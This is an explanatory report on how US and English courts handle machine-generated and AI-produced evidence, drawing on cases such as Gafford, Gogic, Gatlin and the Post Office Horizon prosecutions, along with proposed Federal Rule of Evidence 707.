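# Machine-generated evidence in courts and the line between presenting facts and advocating

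## How courts take in evidence, and four things a machine can tell them

Machine-generated evidence is information that a device or program produces and a party offers to a court, from a GPS position to a chatbot's analysis of a dispute. Courts have relied on cameras and scientific instruments for well over a century. Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) recounts that judges were dealing with blood tests and a breath tester named the Drunk-O-Meter by the 1940s, printouts from commercial tabulating machines by the 1960s, and, more recently, proprietary software that diagnoses illness or interprets mixtures of DNA.

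The rules on what a court may do with such output developed around human witnesses. US federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) prints them as they stood in December 2024. The rules govern civil and criminal trials, but apart from those on privilege, they do not apply to sentencing or bail decisions.

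### A logged speed, from offer to verdict

In a hypothetical case, driver A is traveling along a main road with a 40 mph limit when driver B pulls out of a side road, past a stop sign. The cars collide, B breaks a leg, and B sues A. A's car has an event recorder, a unit that stores data from the last seconds before an impact, and it logged 52 mph at the moment A braked. B's lawyer wants the jury to see that entry, so B is its proponent, the party offering the evidence, and A is the opponent. The jury is the fact-finder, which means it decides what happened. In other proceedings, the fact-finder is a judge sitting alone or an arbitrator.

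The entry must first be relevant. Under Rule 401, it need only have some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Relevant evidence comes in unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule keeps it out. The broadest of those other rules is Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. That danger is small for a bare number and would be greater for an animation of the crash with a scream added to the soundtrack.

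B must also authenticate the entry, which means showing that it is what B claims it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support that finding, so an investigator's testimony that she downloaded the file from A's car would probably suffice. Under Rule 901(b)(9), B can also authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that the system produces an accurate result. A qualified person's written certificate can take the place of a live witness.

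It is odd for a rule about authenticity to mention accuracy, since a genuine download from a faulty recorder is authentic but wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) collects nineteen federal opinions, issued between January 2020 and April 2026, that discuss the rule. In several of them, the judge conflated authenticity with accuracy by requiring proof that the item was accurate before accepting it as genuine. One court in Mississippi declined to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the nineteen cases. The sample is small, and written opinions don't cover trials in which nobody objects.

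The discussion so far has concerned admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the entry at all. The judge decides that under Rule 104, out of the jury's hearing where justice requires it. If the entry is admitted, the jury decides its weight, or how much it counts. To reduce that weight, A's lawyer can cross-examine the investigator. She can also call a mechanic to testify that A had fitted undersized tires, which turn faster than the originals and so inflate a speed calculated from wheel rotation. If the judge admits the entry for one purpose but not another, either side may ask for a limiting instruction, in which the judge tells jurors how they may use it.

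After the jury deliberates, Rule 606 bars jurors, with narrow exceptions, from testifying about their discussions or what influenced their votes. So a losing party usually cannot challenge the verdict with juror testimony about how much the 52 mph figure mattered.

### Witnesses, experts and advocates

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 602*, a lay witness, one who does not testify as an expert, may speak only about matters within personal knowledge. A bystander can describe a crash she saw but not one she only heard about. Lay witnesses may offer an opinion only if it rests on their own perception, helps the jury and needs no specialized knowledge. For example, a bystander could say of a driver, "He was going very fast." Lawyers can test a witness's observations on cross-examination, by asking where she was standing or how long she watched, and the jury draws the conclusions. The official notes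 printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) illustrate the limit on lay opinion with a Tennessee case. A lay witness with experience may testify that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma.

Experts may go further because jurors sometimes need help to evaluate the facts. The drafters' test was whether an untrained person could settle the issue sensibly without someone who understands the subject. They allowed an expert either to explain the principles and leave the jury to apply them, or to take "the further step of suggesting the inference" that follows.

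Rule 702 sets the conditions. The expert needs relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the proponent must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or determine a fact in issue;
- (b) the expert had enough facts or data to work from;
- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable;
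- (d) the opinion applies those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

This text builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges gatekeepers against unreliable expert testimony. The Court listed five factors for them to consider: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. No factor is decisive. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all experts, not just scientists. The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule only in 2023, because many judges had been treating doubts about an expert's data, or about how the expert applied the method, as questions of weight for the jury.

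Expert evidence must be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct. Two experts who reach opposite results may both testify if both used sound methods. The *Daubert* Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof as ways to challenge evidence that is "shaky but admissible."

An expert testifies under oath, can face questions about the data behind the opinion, and may not claim more than the method supports. In a closing speech, a lawyer selects and arranges material to urge a conclusion, within the limits of the evidence, and everyone in the room knows which side the lawyer represents. Expert testimony can also become advocacy, since parties choose their own experts, so judges sometimes ask whether an expert formed an opinion through independent research or expressly to testify. Under Rule 706 a judge may also appoint an expert,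 who must disclose any findings to the parties and whom any party may cross-examine.

### Nobody can cross-examine a program

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as proof that what it asserts is true. The rules generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the absent speaker may have lied, misremembered, misperceived or spoken ambiguously, and the jury cannot see them cross-examined. But Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion, so the hearsay rule does not cover a recorder's log.

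Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, on trial for illegally re-entering the United States, said officers had arrested him in Mexico. An officer had recorded GPS coordinates, and Google Earth marked them with a tack on the US side of the border. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a tack the program places and labels automatically is not hearsay. The judges acknowledged that it would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. They said concerns about malfunction and tampering fall under the rules of authentication, but the defendant had not raised an authentication objection at trial.

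Roth accepts that machine output is not hearsay but denies that this makes it reliable. Machines do not forget or feel tempted to lie, but they can mislead in other ways. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. A thermometer in front of an air duct accurately measures the air from the duct rather than the temperature of the room. Breath testers estimate blood alcohol from breath alcohol using a ratio that some defense experts say varies appreciably from person to person.

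Calling the programmer to the stand does not solve the problem either. Someone who designs a machine to record events has not witnessed them, and the engineer who built A's recorder knows nothing about A's speed. An expert who merely reads a machine's result aloud may lend it what Roth calls "a veneer of scrutiny". Her remedies mostly concern access. She would let opponents run the machine with different inputs before trial, see its earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code, and impeach it with its inconsistencies. She opposes a general ban on risky machines, since human frailty is a large part of why courts turned to machines. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth extends the complaint to absent human speakers and even to animals, whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose either.

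The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules has identified a similar problem. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and an AI process cannot be cross-examined. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on the output, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output alone or through a technician who only pressed the button. A proposed Rule 707, still under study, would close that gap. The committee also expects opponents to find it harder to attack the weight of AI output than the weight of an expert's testimony, and its draft note suggests a limiting instruction telling jurors that such evidence is subject to error.

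In a criminal trial, the defendant can also object under the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause, which gives the accused the right to face "the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the clause has covered "testimonial" statements, broadly those whose primary purpose is to establish past events for a later prosecution. The Supreme Court has applied it to laboratory reports that human analysts wrote with the help of machines. The Court has not yet ruled on statements that a machine generates by itself, and in a 2011 concurrence Justice Sotomayor expressly left open whether prosecutors could introduce raw machine data alongside an expert's testimony.

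Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, argues that when a machine's output is testimonial, the prosecution must produce a live person closely connected with the system or lose the evidence. Welton (2024) answers judges who think that confronting the machine itself is impossible or impractical, and gives defendants practical guidance on doing it. Their disagreement is about the purpose of confrontation. If the aim is to catch errors, a defendant may gain more from a week examining the software than from an hour questioning its maintainer. Coleman argues that confrontation also protects the dignity of the accused, who is entitled to face a human accuser, and that access to the software cannot provide this. *Crawford* helps him against a prosecutor who argues that the machine is accurate, because the Court refused to exempt reliable statements, but it does not settle whether confrontation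 requires a live witness or access to the source code.

### Reading, inference, conclusion, argument

These rules sort evidence mainly by its source, which may be a lay witness, an expert, a person out of court, or a process. Roth likewise sorts machine evidence by source, from cameras and basic instruments through business records to software built for litigation, and asks whether each kind requires jurors to trust that the machine is right about something. The categories below are this report's own and sort machine outputs by how much of the fact-finder's work they have already done, and for whom.

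| Kind | What the machine delivers | In the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A recorded measurement | "52 mph when the brakes came on" |
| Inference | An estimate drawn from data | "Braking distance about 129 feet; at 40 mph, about 76 feet" |
| Conclusion | An answer to the ultimate issue, the very question the fact-finder must decide | "Driver A was at fault" |
| Argument | Material selected or worded to win for one side | A report that lists A's errors and none of B's |

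A reading raises simple questions about whether it came from the right car at the right moment and whether the sensor was working. Even a reading can involve a little calculation, as the undersized tires showed, but a mechanic can check it.

An inference adds assumptions. A standard approximation for the braking distance in feet on a level road is *d* = *v*² / (30 × *f*), where *v* is the speed in miles per hour and *f* measures the road's grip. Suppose A braked 110 feet from B's car. On dry asphalt, with *f* at 0.7, a car needs about 129 feet to stop from 52 mph and about 76 from 40 mph, so A would have stopped in time at the legal speed. On a wet road, with *f* at 0.4, the distances are about 225 and 133 feet, so A would have hit B even at the limit, though at roughly 17 mph instead of 37. The log is the same in both cases, so whether A's speeding caused the collision depends on *f*, which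 the recorder never measured. Under Rule 702, the questions are whether there was enough data to estimate *f*, whether the formula is sound for this road, and whether the program used the value for the right weather.

Physics alone cannot establish that "Driver A was at fault." That conclusion also requires a standard of reasonable driving and a judgment about how A's speeding compares with B's failure to stop. US federal law does not exclude an opinion merely because it reaches the ultimate issue, though a juror who accepts this one has little left to decide. Such a conclusion can still be neutral. Suppose a program applies the same checklist to both drivers, using complete data that neither party chose. If B had been speeding and A had run the stop sign, the program would have found B at fault. Its output may be wrong, or its checklist poor, without being biased toward either driver.

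The report that lists only A's errors would not change in that way. It states that A was 12 mph over the limit, that A's phone had received a message forty seconds earlier, that A's front tires were nearly bald, and that A had been driving for nine hours. Each statement would pass a check against the recorder, the phone or the tires. The report leaves out the stop sign, but no test of accuracy will reveal that, because every statement in it is true. Wording can also tilt a true statement. For example, "12 mph over the limit" and "30 percent over the limit" describe the same speed.

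Existing law partly helps A. Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other may require any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time. That could help if the program also produced a page on B's driving and B's lawyer left it out. If the lawyer asked the program only for A's mistakes, no such page exists, and A has to notice the omission and prove the stop sign some other way. Lawyers routinely recite one-sided lists of facts like these four in closing speeches, where jurors know which side the lawyer represents, but jurors who see the list on a printout may mistake it for a set of instrument readings.

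## Machine results accepted without an expert: the AirTag, Sky and Horizon cases

In the crash example, a mechanic could check the speed log, and A's lawyer could ask which value of *f* went into the braking estimate. Many machine results reach court without a witness who could answer such questions. The witness only received the file or looked at the screen, and the court then treats an inference as a reading because nobody present can explain how the machine produced it. In US federal courts, the main check on these results is often Rule 901(b)(9), which calls for evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. English criminal courts require less, since they presume that a computer was working properly until someone gives them reason to doubt it.

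### An AirTag in the mail

Robert Gafford delivered mail on a rural route in Scott County, Missouri. From the summer of 2021, Karen and Doug Ressel, who lived on the route, noticed that expected mail was not arriving. Gafford told his supervisor that their mailbox was in an unsafe place, and he refused to deliver there even after the supervisor ordered him to. In April 2022, Karen Ressel put an Apple AirTag, a coin-sized tracker that shows its position on the owner's phone, into an envelope addressed to herself and mailed it. Her phone later showed the tracker at an address she did not know. The supervisor found that the address was Gafford's home.

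Gafford objected at trial that Ressel could not lay a foundation for this evidence because she did not know how an AirTag works inside. In *United States v. Robert Gafford*, Chief Judge Colloton (2025) held for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that her testimony was enough. She had used the AirTag before to locate her children and found it reliable. She had also tested it by mailing it to her brother-in-law, and when the envelope arrived, her phone showed the AirTag at his house.

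The test run was sensible because Ressel knew the right answer from another source. Under Rule 901, the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the process accurate, and one correct answer together with a family's experience can support that finding. The appeals court also owed the trial judge some deference, since it reviews such rulings only for abuse of discretion.

One successful test is weak evidence that a tracker is reliable, because a tracker that was wrong half the time would pass it half the time. To be 95 percent confident that a tracker errs less than one time in twenty, a tester needs 59 correct results in a row, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05.

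Ressel's jurors did not need that error rate. A faulty tracker might have shown any address in the area, but this tracker showed the home of the man who was supposed to deliver the envelope. If it failed one time in five, and a failure was equally likely to show any of 1,000 addresses, the chance of it showing Gafford's house by accident would be 1 in 5,000.

The court did not ask how often AirTags err, how far off they can be or how old a displayed position may be. It also called the AirTag a global positioning system device, but an AirTag has no satellite receiver. It sends out a Bluetooth signal, and Apple devices that come within range report their own locations through Apple's network. The dot on Ressel's phone was therefore a small inference that the tracker was close to another device whose position Apple knew. The distance between the two hardly matters for a house on a country road,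 but in an apartment building it could make an envelope appear to be in the wrong home. A witness in Ressel's position could not warn the jury of that.

The court probably did not need more in this case, because anyone can buy an AirTag and repeat the test, which gave Gafford a fair chance to show that it misreports. There was also other evidence against him. On April 12 a postal agent placed an envelope with a separate transmitter in Gafford's tray, and agents who stopped him after work found the envelope in his glove compartment with two other pieces of the Ressels' mail. The jury convicted him of delaying and embezzling mail, and he served a fourteen-month sentence. But the Eighth Circuit approved the AirTag testimony without relying on the transmitter, so a prosecutor may cite the decision in a case where a tracker is the only evidence. A judge in such a case would have good reason to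 ask how the device finds its position and when it last did so.

In a 2026 memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, wrote that the foundation in Ressel is sufficient only under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9). He sees the case as an example of what will happen if machine learning is not held to the standards of Rule 702. He is right about the standard, but the AirTag is a poor stand-in for machine learning because a layperson can check its reported location against a known address, and no layperson can do the same for software that interprets a mixture of DNA.

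### Rule 901(b)(9) in practice

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* covers nineteen cases, including Gafford's. Twelve were civil and seven criminal, and appeals courts wrote only three of the opinions. In twelve cases, judges found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Almost all the disputes concerned phones, computers or location systems, and the evidence included electronic banking records, vehicle GPS data, emails, and a cell phone video of a laundromat's surveillance video.

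Capra had defended the rule partly for the sake of simple machines such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. None of the nineteen opinions involved such a machine, though their use may be too routine to produce an opinion.

The study also found that parties can usually avoid Rule 901(b)(9). Thirteen opinions discussed the alternative of ordinary testimony from a witness who knows that the item is genuine, which need not show that its contents are accurate. In the seventeen cases where the proponent did not rely on the rule, courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in ten.

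Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, wants Rule 901(b)(9) repealed because he thinks accuracy belongs under the stricter standard of Rule 702. The essay agrees that the accuracy requirement is in the wrong place but would keep it for now, because laypeople may present data from complicated systems that do not use AI. The proposed Rule 707, as the committee redrafted it in May 2026, would cover only the products of AI, so Rule 901(b)(9) may be the only provision that requires proponents to address the accuracy of other systems. It is a modest safeguard because proponents rarely use it, but judges sometimes apply it strictly.

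### Sky messages in a spreadsheet

One judge who did so presided over the prosecution of Goran Gogic, a former heavyweight boxer from Montenegro. Prosecutors in Brooklyn accused him of coordinating the shipment of more than 20 tons of cocaine through US ports. They wanted to show jurors messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service that a Canadian company sold preinstalled on phones.

In a January 2025 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw as *United States of America v. Goran Gogic*, Judge Ross described how the Sky messages reached Brooklyn. Belgian, Dutch and French investigators traced Sky's servers to France, where a judge authorized them to intercept the traffic from June 2019. They later worked out how to decrypt it. According to European press reports, they collected more than a billion messages from about 170,000 users. A US agent asked France for the data on two accounts thought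 to be Gogic's, and French officials sent folders of spreadsheets with a signed certificate. Many of the spreadsheets held only one side of a conversation.

Ross declined to exclude the messages so long before trial, but encouraged the prosecutors to address authentication. By October 2025 they still had little beyond the certificate, which stated in general terms that the files came from an "electronic storage medium" holding data that European police had collected. They said they had no technical knowledge of how the police had captured or decrypted the messages. In its October ruling, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprints in part, the court said the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of that information." It held the spreadsheets inadmissible unless the prosecutors offered further evidence of accuracy, for example from a person with personal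 knowledge.

The prosecutors may have been able to run a test like Ressel's. According to Ross's opinion, the case file included screenshots of messages between a government witness and a device thought to belong to Gogic. If the same messages appeared word for word in the French spreadsheets, jurors could have compared the machine's output with a known answer.

Decryption is also partly self-checking, because a wrong key produces gibberish. Fluent messages that discuss drug trafficking and refer to the ships on which agents found cocaine are unlikely to result from a decryption error. But legible text does not prove that a conversation is complete or that the software assigned each message to the right account. Those points depend on how the police sorted the data, and the defense contended that the police had probably used AI to build the spreadsheets.

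No one could tell the jury about that stage. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Legal Expert Was Barred From Testifying About the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the court allowed defense expert Andreas Milch, a German lawyer and certified forensics specialist, to testify about the spreadsheets' format, their contents and digital forensic standards. It barred him from testifying about how the police captured and decrypted the messages or whether they used AI, because it found his views on those subjects speculative. The defense also could not get the underlying data from the prosecutors, who did not have it. Ross had ruled that they had no duty to obtain it from France.

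European courts have responded differently to challenges to Sky data. Computer Weekly reported in January 2026 that a court in València had rejected Sky evidence because prosecutors could not prove their case with digital material when the defendants had been refused the raw data. It also reported that a court in Antwerp agreed to consider a defense expert's findings on Sky data but would not postpone the trial for further analysis of the data's reliability.

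Capra suggests that the Brooklyn court arguably erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity. He thinks it probably did so because no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable, and Rule 702 did not apply because the prosecutors offered no expert. No higher court has settled the point in Gogic's case. The judge dismissed the jury just before opening statements in November 2025, after someone offered a juror $100,000 to acquit. ABC News' *Ex-boxer Goran Gogic pleads guilty to drug charge* (2026) reports that Gogic admitted a year later to conspiring to smuggle the cocaine. His plea suggests that the prosecutors charged the right man, but it does not show whether the spreadsheets were complete.

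### A face match behind an eyewitness

A machine's result can also cause harm when no party offers it to a jury. In a 2025 investigation for *The Washington Post*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer describe how a St. Louis detective uploaded a still from a blurry video of an attack to facial recognition software. The attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names and photographs, including Christopher Gatlin's, and the detective built a case against him. The city had warned officers in its own policy that such results are "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

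Detectives then showed the victim a set of photographs. According to the AI Incident Database's account, which draws on body-camera footage, he said he felt he did not remember what the attacker looked like. He narrowed the set to two, put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to the other man. Moments later he brought Gatlin's picture back, unsure which of the two it had been, and a detective prompted him to think about complexion, hair and clothing. He then identified Gatlin. *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*, published by the Kansas City Defender, a campaigning outlet, reports that Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) gives about two years. Prosecutors dropped the case after the footage came to light.

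The software produced a list of people who resembled a poor image, which is a weak inference. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the image to make the list, a search of 300,000 photographs will return about three such people, whether or not the attacker's photograph is in the collection. Once a victim picks one of them, the victim may testify as a lay eyewitness to what they saw, without any showing under Rule 702.

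The victim's choice from a line-up adds less than it seems to, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made this argument in a brief for a Detroit woman, described on its *Woodruff v. Oliver* page. A line-up that surrounds a false match with fillers who look less like the culprit steers the witness toward the false match. The judge in that case ruled for the defendant without a trial in August 2025. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a faulty match.

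Gatlin sued the police under the federal statute that allows people to claim damages for constitutional violations. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a federal court in Missouri refused to dismiss his claim that the St. Louis police had failed to train officers in using the software. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the decision does not settle the facts or whether face matches are admissible. The source of the photographs is also unclear. Capra's memorandum describes a database mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets, while MacMillan and his colleagues describe arrest mug shots. Gatlin has since added Amazon Web Services, which supplied the software, as a defendant. The company says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

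### Horizon and the computer presumed to be working

The English Post Office prosecutions went further than any of these cases, because in many of them the machine's figure was the only evidence of a crime. Horizon is the sales and accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, built by the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, sub-postmasters, the self-employed contractors who run most branches, counted their cash and stock and compared the total with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. When the count came up short, the Post Office demanded the difference. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting.

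A shortfall is the difference between the cash a branch holds and the cash the software calculates it should hold. It can look like a direct measurement, but it is correct only if the software has recorded every transaction once and accurately. In 2015 Horizon recorded a single £8,000 transfer of cash to a branch serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 missing, although nobody had lost or taken any money.

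Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required some proof that a computer had been operating properly before an English criminal court could use its records. The requirement was not demanding. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills although she was no computer expert, much as Ressel vouched for her AirTag. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, reasoning that most computer errors are either easy to detect or caused by mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament agreed, and courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable.

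Sub-postmasters could rarely produce evidence that Horizon was faulty, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did challenge the system, and her lawyers instructed a computer expert. A jury convicted her of theft in October 2010, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months while she was pregnant. At about the time of her trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had produced mismatched accounts at some 60 branches, and a note of the discussions recorded that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Her defense did not learn of the bug. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Some Horizon cases therefore did have an expert, but his evidence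 made the figures look better tested than they were.

A civil claim by 555 sub-postmasters, *Bates v Post Office*, exposed Horizon's faults. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office*, in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it and called the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. It quashed convictions only where Horizon data was essential to the prosecution and no independent evidence showed an actual loss. By that standard Gafford's conviction would stand, since agents found the missing mail in his car.

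More than 900 people were convicted in cases that drew on Horizon data, about 700 of them in the Post Office's own prosecutions. Appeals had cleared fewer than 100 by January 2024. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which in May 2024 quashed all qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own act. The legislation did not change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

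A group of lawyers and computer scientists that included the barrister Paul Marshall had already proposed a replacement. The party relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known bugs, its error logs and how its owners managed changes to it. The party would have to prove that the record was reliable only if that material raised doubts. This would have addressed the difficulty in Misra's case, because it places the first duty on whoever holds the fault records.

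The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025, and the presumption still applied when the consultation closed. The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates and excluding material such as text messages and digital photographs. Such a reform would cover Horizon's shortfalls. The Sky spreadsheets would be harder to classify, because they consist of text messages that software had decrypted, sorted and assigned to an account before any court saw them.

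## Proposed US Rule 707 on evidence produced by artificial intelligence

Proposed Rule 707, the main US proposal, would apply when a party offers a machine's output without calling an expert, and the same statement from a person would require expert testimony. The party would have to show the judge that the output is reliable under the standard Rule 702 sets for experts. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a text in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but it has not adopted either version and may yet shelve the project.

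### From publication to a standstill

Federal evidence rules take years to make. After the committee drafts a rule, its supervising body, the Standing Committee, decides whether to release it for public comment. If the rule advances after the comment period, it goes to the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, then to the Supreme Court, and finally to Congress, which can block it.

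In May 2025 the committee voted to send Rule 707 out for comment, and the Standing Committee agreed in June, but neither vote was an endorsement. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, as saying, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved." Members of his committee told the Standing Committee's audience that they did not necessarily support the text but wanted to hear what others thought of it.

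The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had received no comments on proposed Rule 707 by its meeting of November 5, 2025. It held hearings on January 15 and January 29, 2026. In *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, Overley (2026) called the opposition at the January 29 hearing the most extensive yet, but thought the criticism constructive enough to improve the rule's chances.

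The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 16 deadline. According to the minutes attached to Furman's May 2026 report, 30 supported the rule, but only three did so without reservation, and the other 27 wanted changes. Another 27 opposed it.

On May 7, 2026 the committee would normally have voted on final approval. Its members agreed that the text had changed enough to need another round of public review, but decided not to publish the new version yet. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that technical experts and practicing lawyers look at it first. Furman told the members that even a rule published that summer could not take effect before December 1, 2028. On the same schedule, a rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimated that Rule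 707, in any form, was more than three years away.

The committee set aside its October 15, 2026, meeting in Boston for the experts. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It cited the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking relative to the technology, and the difficulty of defining artificial intelligence.

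### The 2025 text and the May 2026 redraft

Suppose that in the crash case B's lawyer feeds footage from a roadside camera into an AI program, which reports that A would have stopped in time at 40 mph. The only witness is the paralegal who uploaded the footage. She can tell the jury where the file came from, but she doesn't know how the program estimated the road's grip. An engineer who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, and under either version of Rule 707 the program's report would have to meet the same requirements.

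| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated evidence" | Evidence that is a product of artificial intelligence |
| Test | A cross-reference to Rule 702(a)–(d) | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a condition | Ordinarily necessary to show the judge that the output is reliable; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | In the explanatory note only | A condition of admission |
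| Exemption | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may judicially notice |
| Definition of AI | None | Taken from a 2020 federal statute |

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since almost every modern document passes through a machine. The new term is meant to leave out faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents. The committee also dropped the exemption for simple scientific instruments, which critics had called vague. A manufacturer and a defense lawyer, for example, would disagree about whether a breath tester is simple. The redraft instead exempts facts open to judicial notice, which courts can accept without proof under Rule 201 because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra, the committee's reporter, gave the example of distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept in this way.

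Writing out the four requirements changes little in substance, but some commenters had asked for more. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) circulated before its January 15 hearing objected that Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and urged the committee to define standards for machine opinions directly. Capra recommended keeping the tests the same because experts often rely on AI themselves, and their testimony would otherwise have to meet one standard for the expert and a different one for the program.

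The hardest choice was whether to require an expert. Capra offered three versions. The strictest required an expert both to establish reliability before the judge and to face cross-examination at trial. A milder one required an expert only for the judge's ruling. The members preferred a compromise, in which the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge may rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances." The draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Capra's reason for the exception was that AI may improve until a live expert adds nothing.

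The law professor Andrea Roth, whose work on machine testimony helped shape the rule, pointed out that the redraft refers to *providing* an expert, a word she took to be deliberate. In hearings on expert evidence today, a party may offer an expert's conclusions in an affidavit, so under the redraft an expert might satisfy the judge that way and never testify before the jury.

The notice provision requires the proponent to warn the other side in time for it to respond. The published version had left this requirement to the note because the Justice Department and others had raised concerns. Roth would add an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that she will need to call an expert.

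The redraft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments."

The committee also considered adding a subdivision on machine-generated evidence to Rule 702 but concluded that it would not work. Rule 702 had changed only in 2023, and it applies to experts of every kind, so the subdivision would have been too specific for it and hard to draft.

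### What a judge would look for

Judges rely heavily on the explanatory note that accompanies each federal evidence rule. The draft note to Rule 707 lists ways AI output can go wrong: people use a system for a purpose its makers did not intend, the analysis contains errors or gaps, the data or formulas are biased, or nobody can interpret the process. It then lists what a judge should usually examine. The program that reconstructed the crash illustrates each item.

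- **Training data.** The judge would ask whether the data represent the population in the case. Suppose the developer tested the program on 1,000 past crashes, 900 on dry roads and 100 on wet ones. It was wrong in 45 of the dry cases and 40 of the wet ones. The developer can truthfully advertise an error rate of 8.5 percent, but on a wet road the program is wrong 40 percent of the time. If it was raining when A braked, only the second figure matters.
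- **Validation.** Tests must resemble the case at hand. A program that did well on clear daytime video may do badly on a dim roadside camera.
- **Records.** The judge would look at what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether somebody else can reproduce or audit the result. If the same footage yields "would have stopped" on Monday and "would not have stopped" on Tuesday, the jury should not see only Monday's answer.
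- **Independent testing.** Has anyone other than the developer evaluated the system? Can the opponent and outside researchers get access to it, for instance through a research license? Some software companies sell licenses that forbid this.
- **Disclosure.** A's lawyer should receive about as much information on how and why the program works as she would get about a human expert's reasoning.

The checks on records could also reveal slant. The one-sided report on driver A, which lists four true facts and omits the stop sign, would pass most tests of accuracy. But if the system keeps the instructions a user typed, A's lawyer could see that B's lawyer asked only for A's mistakes. A's lawyer could also argue that a report that ignores B's driving does not rest on sufficient facts, as the rule would require. The note focuses on error, however, and none of its checks is designed to detect whether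 the user steered the output toward one side.

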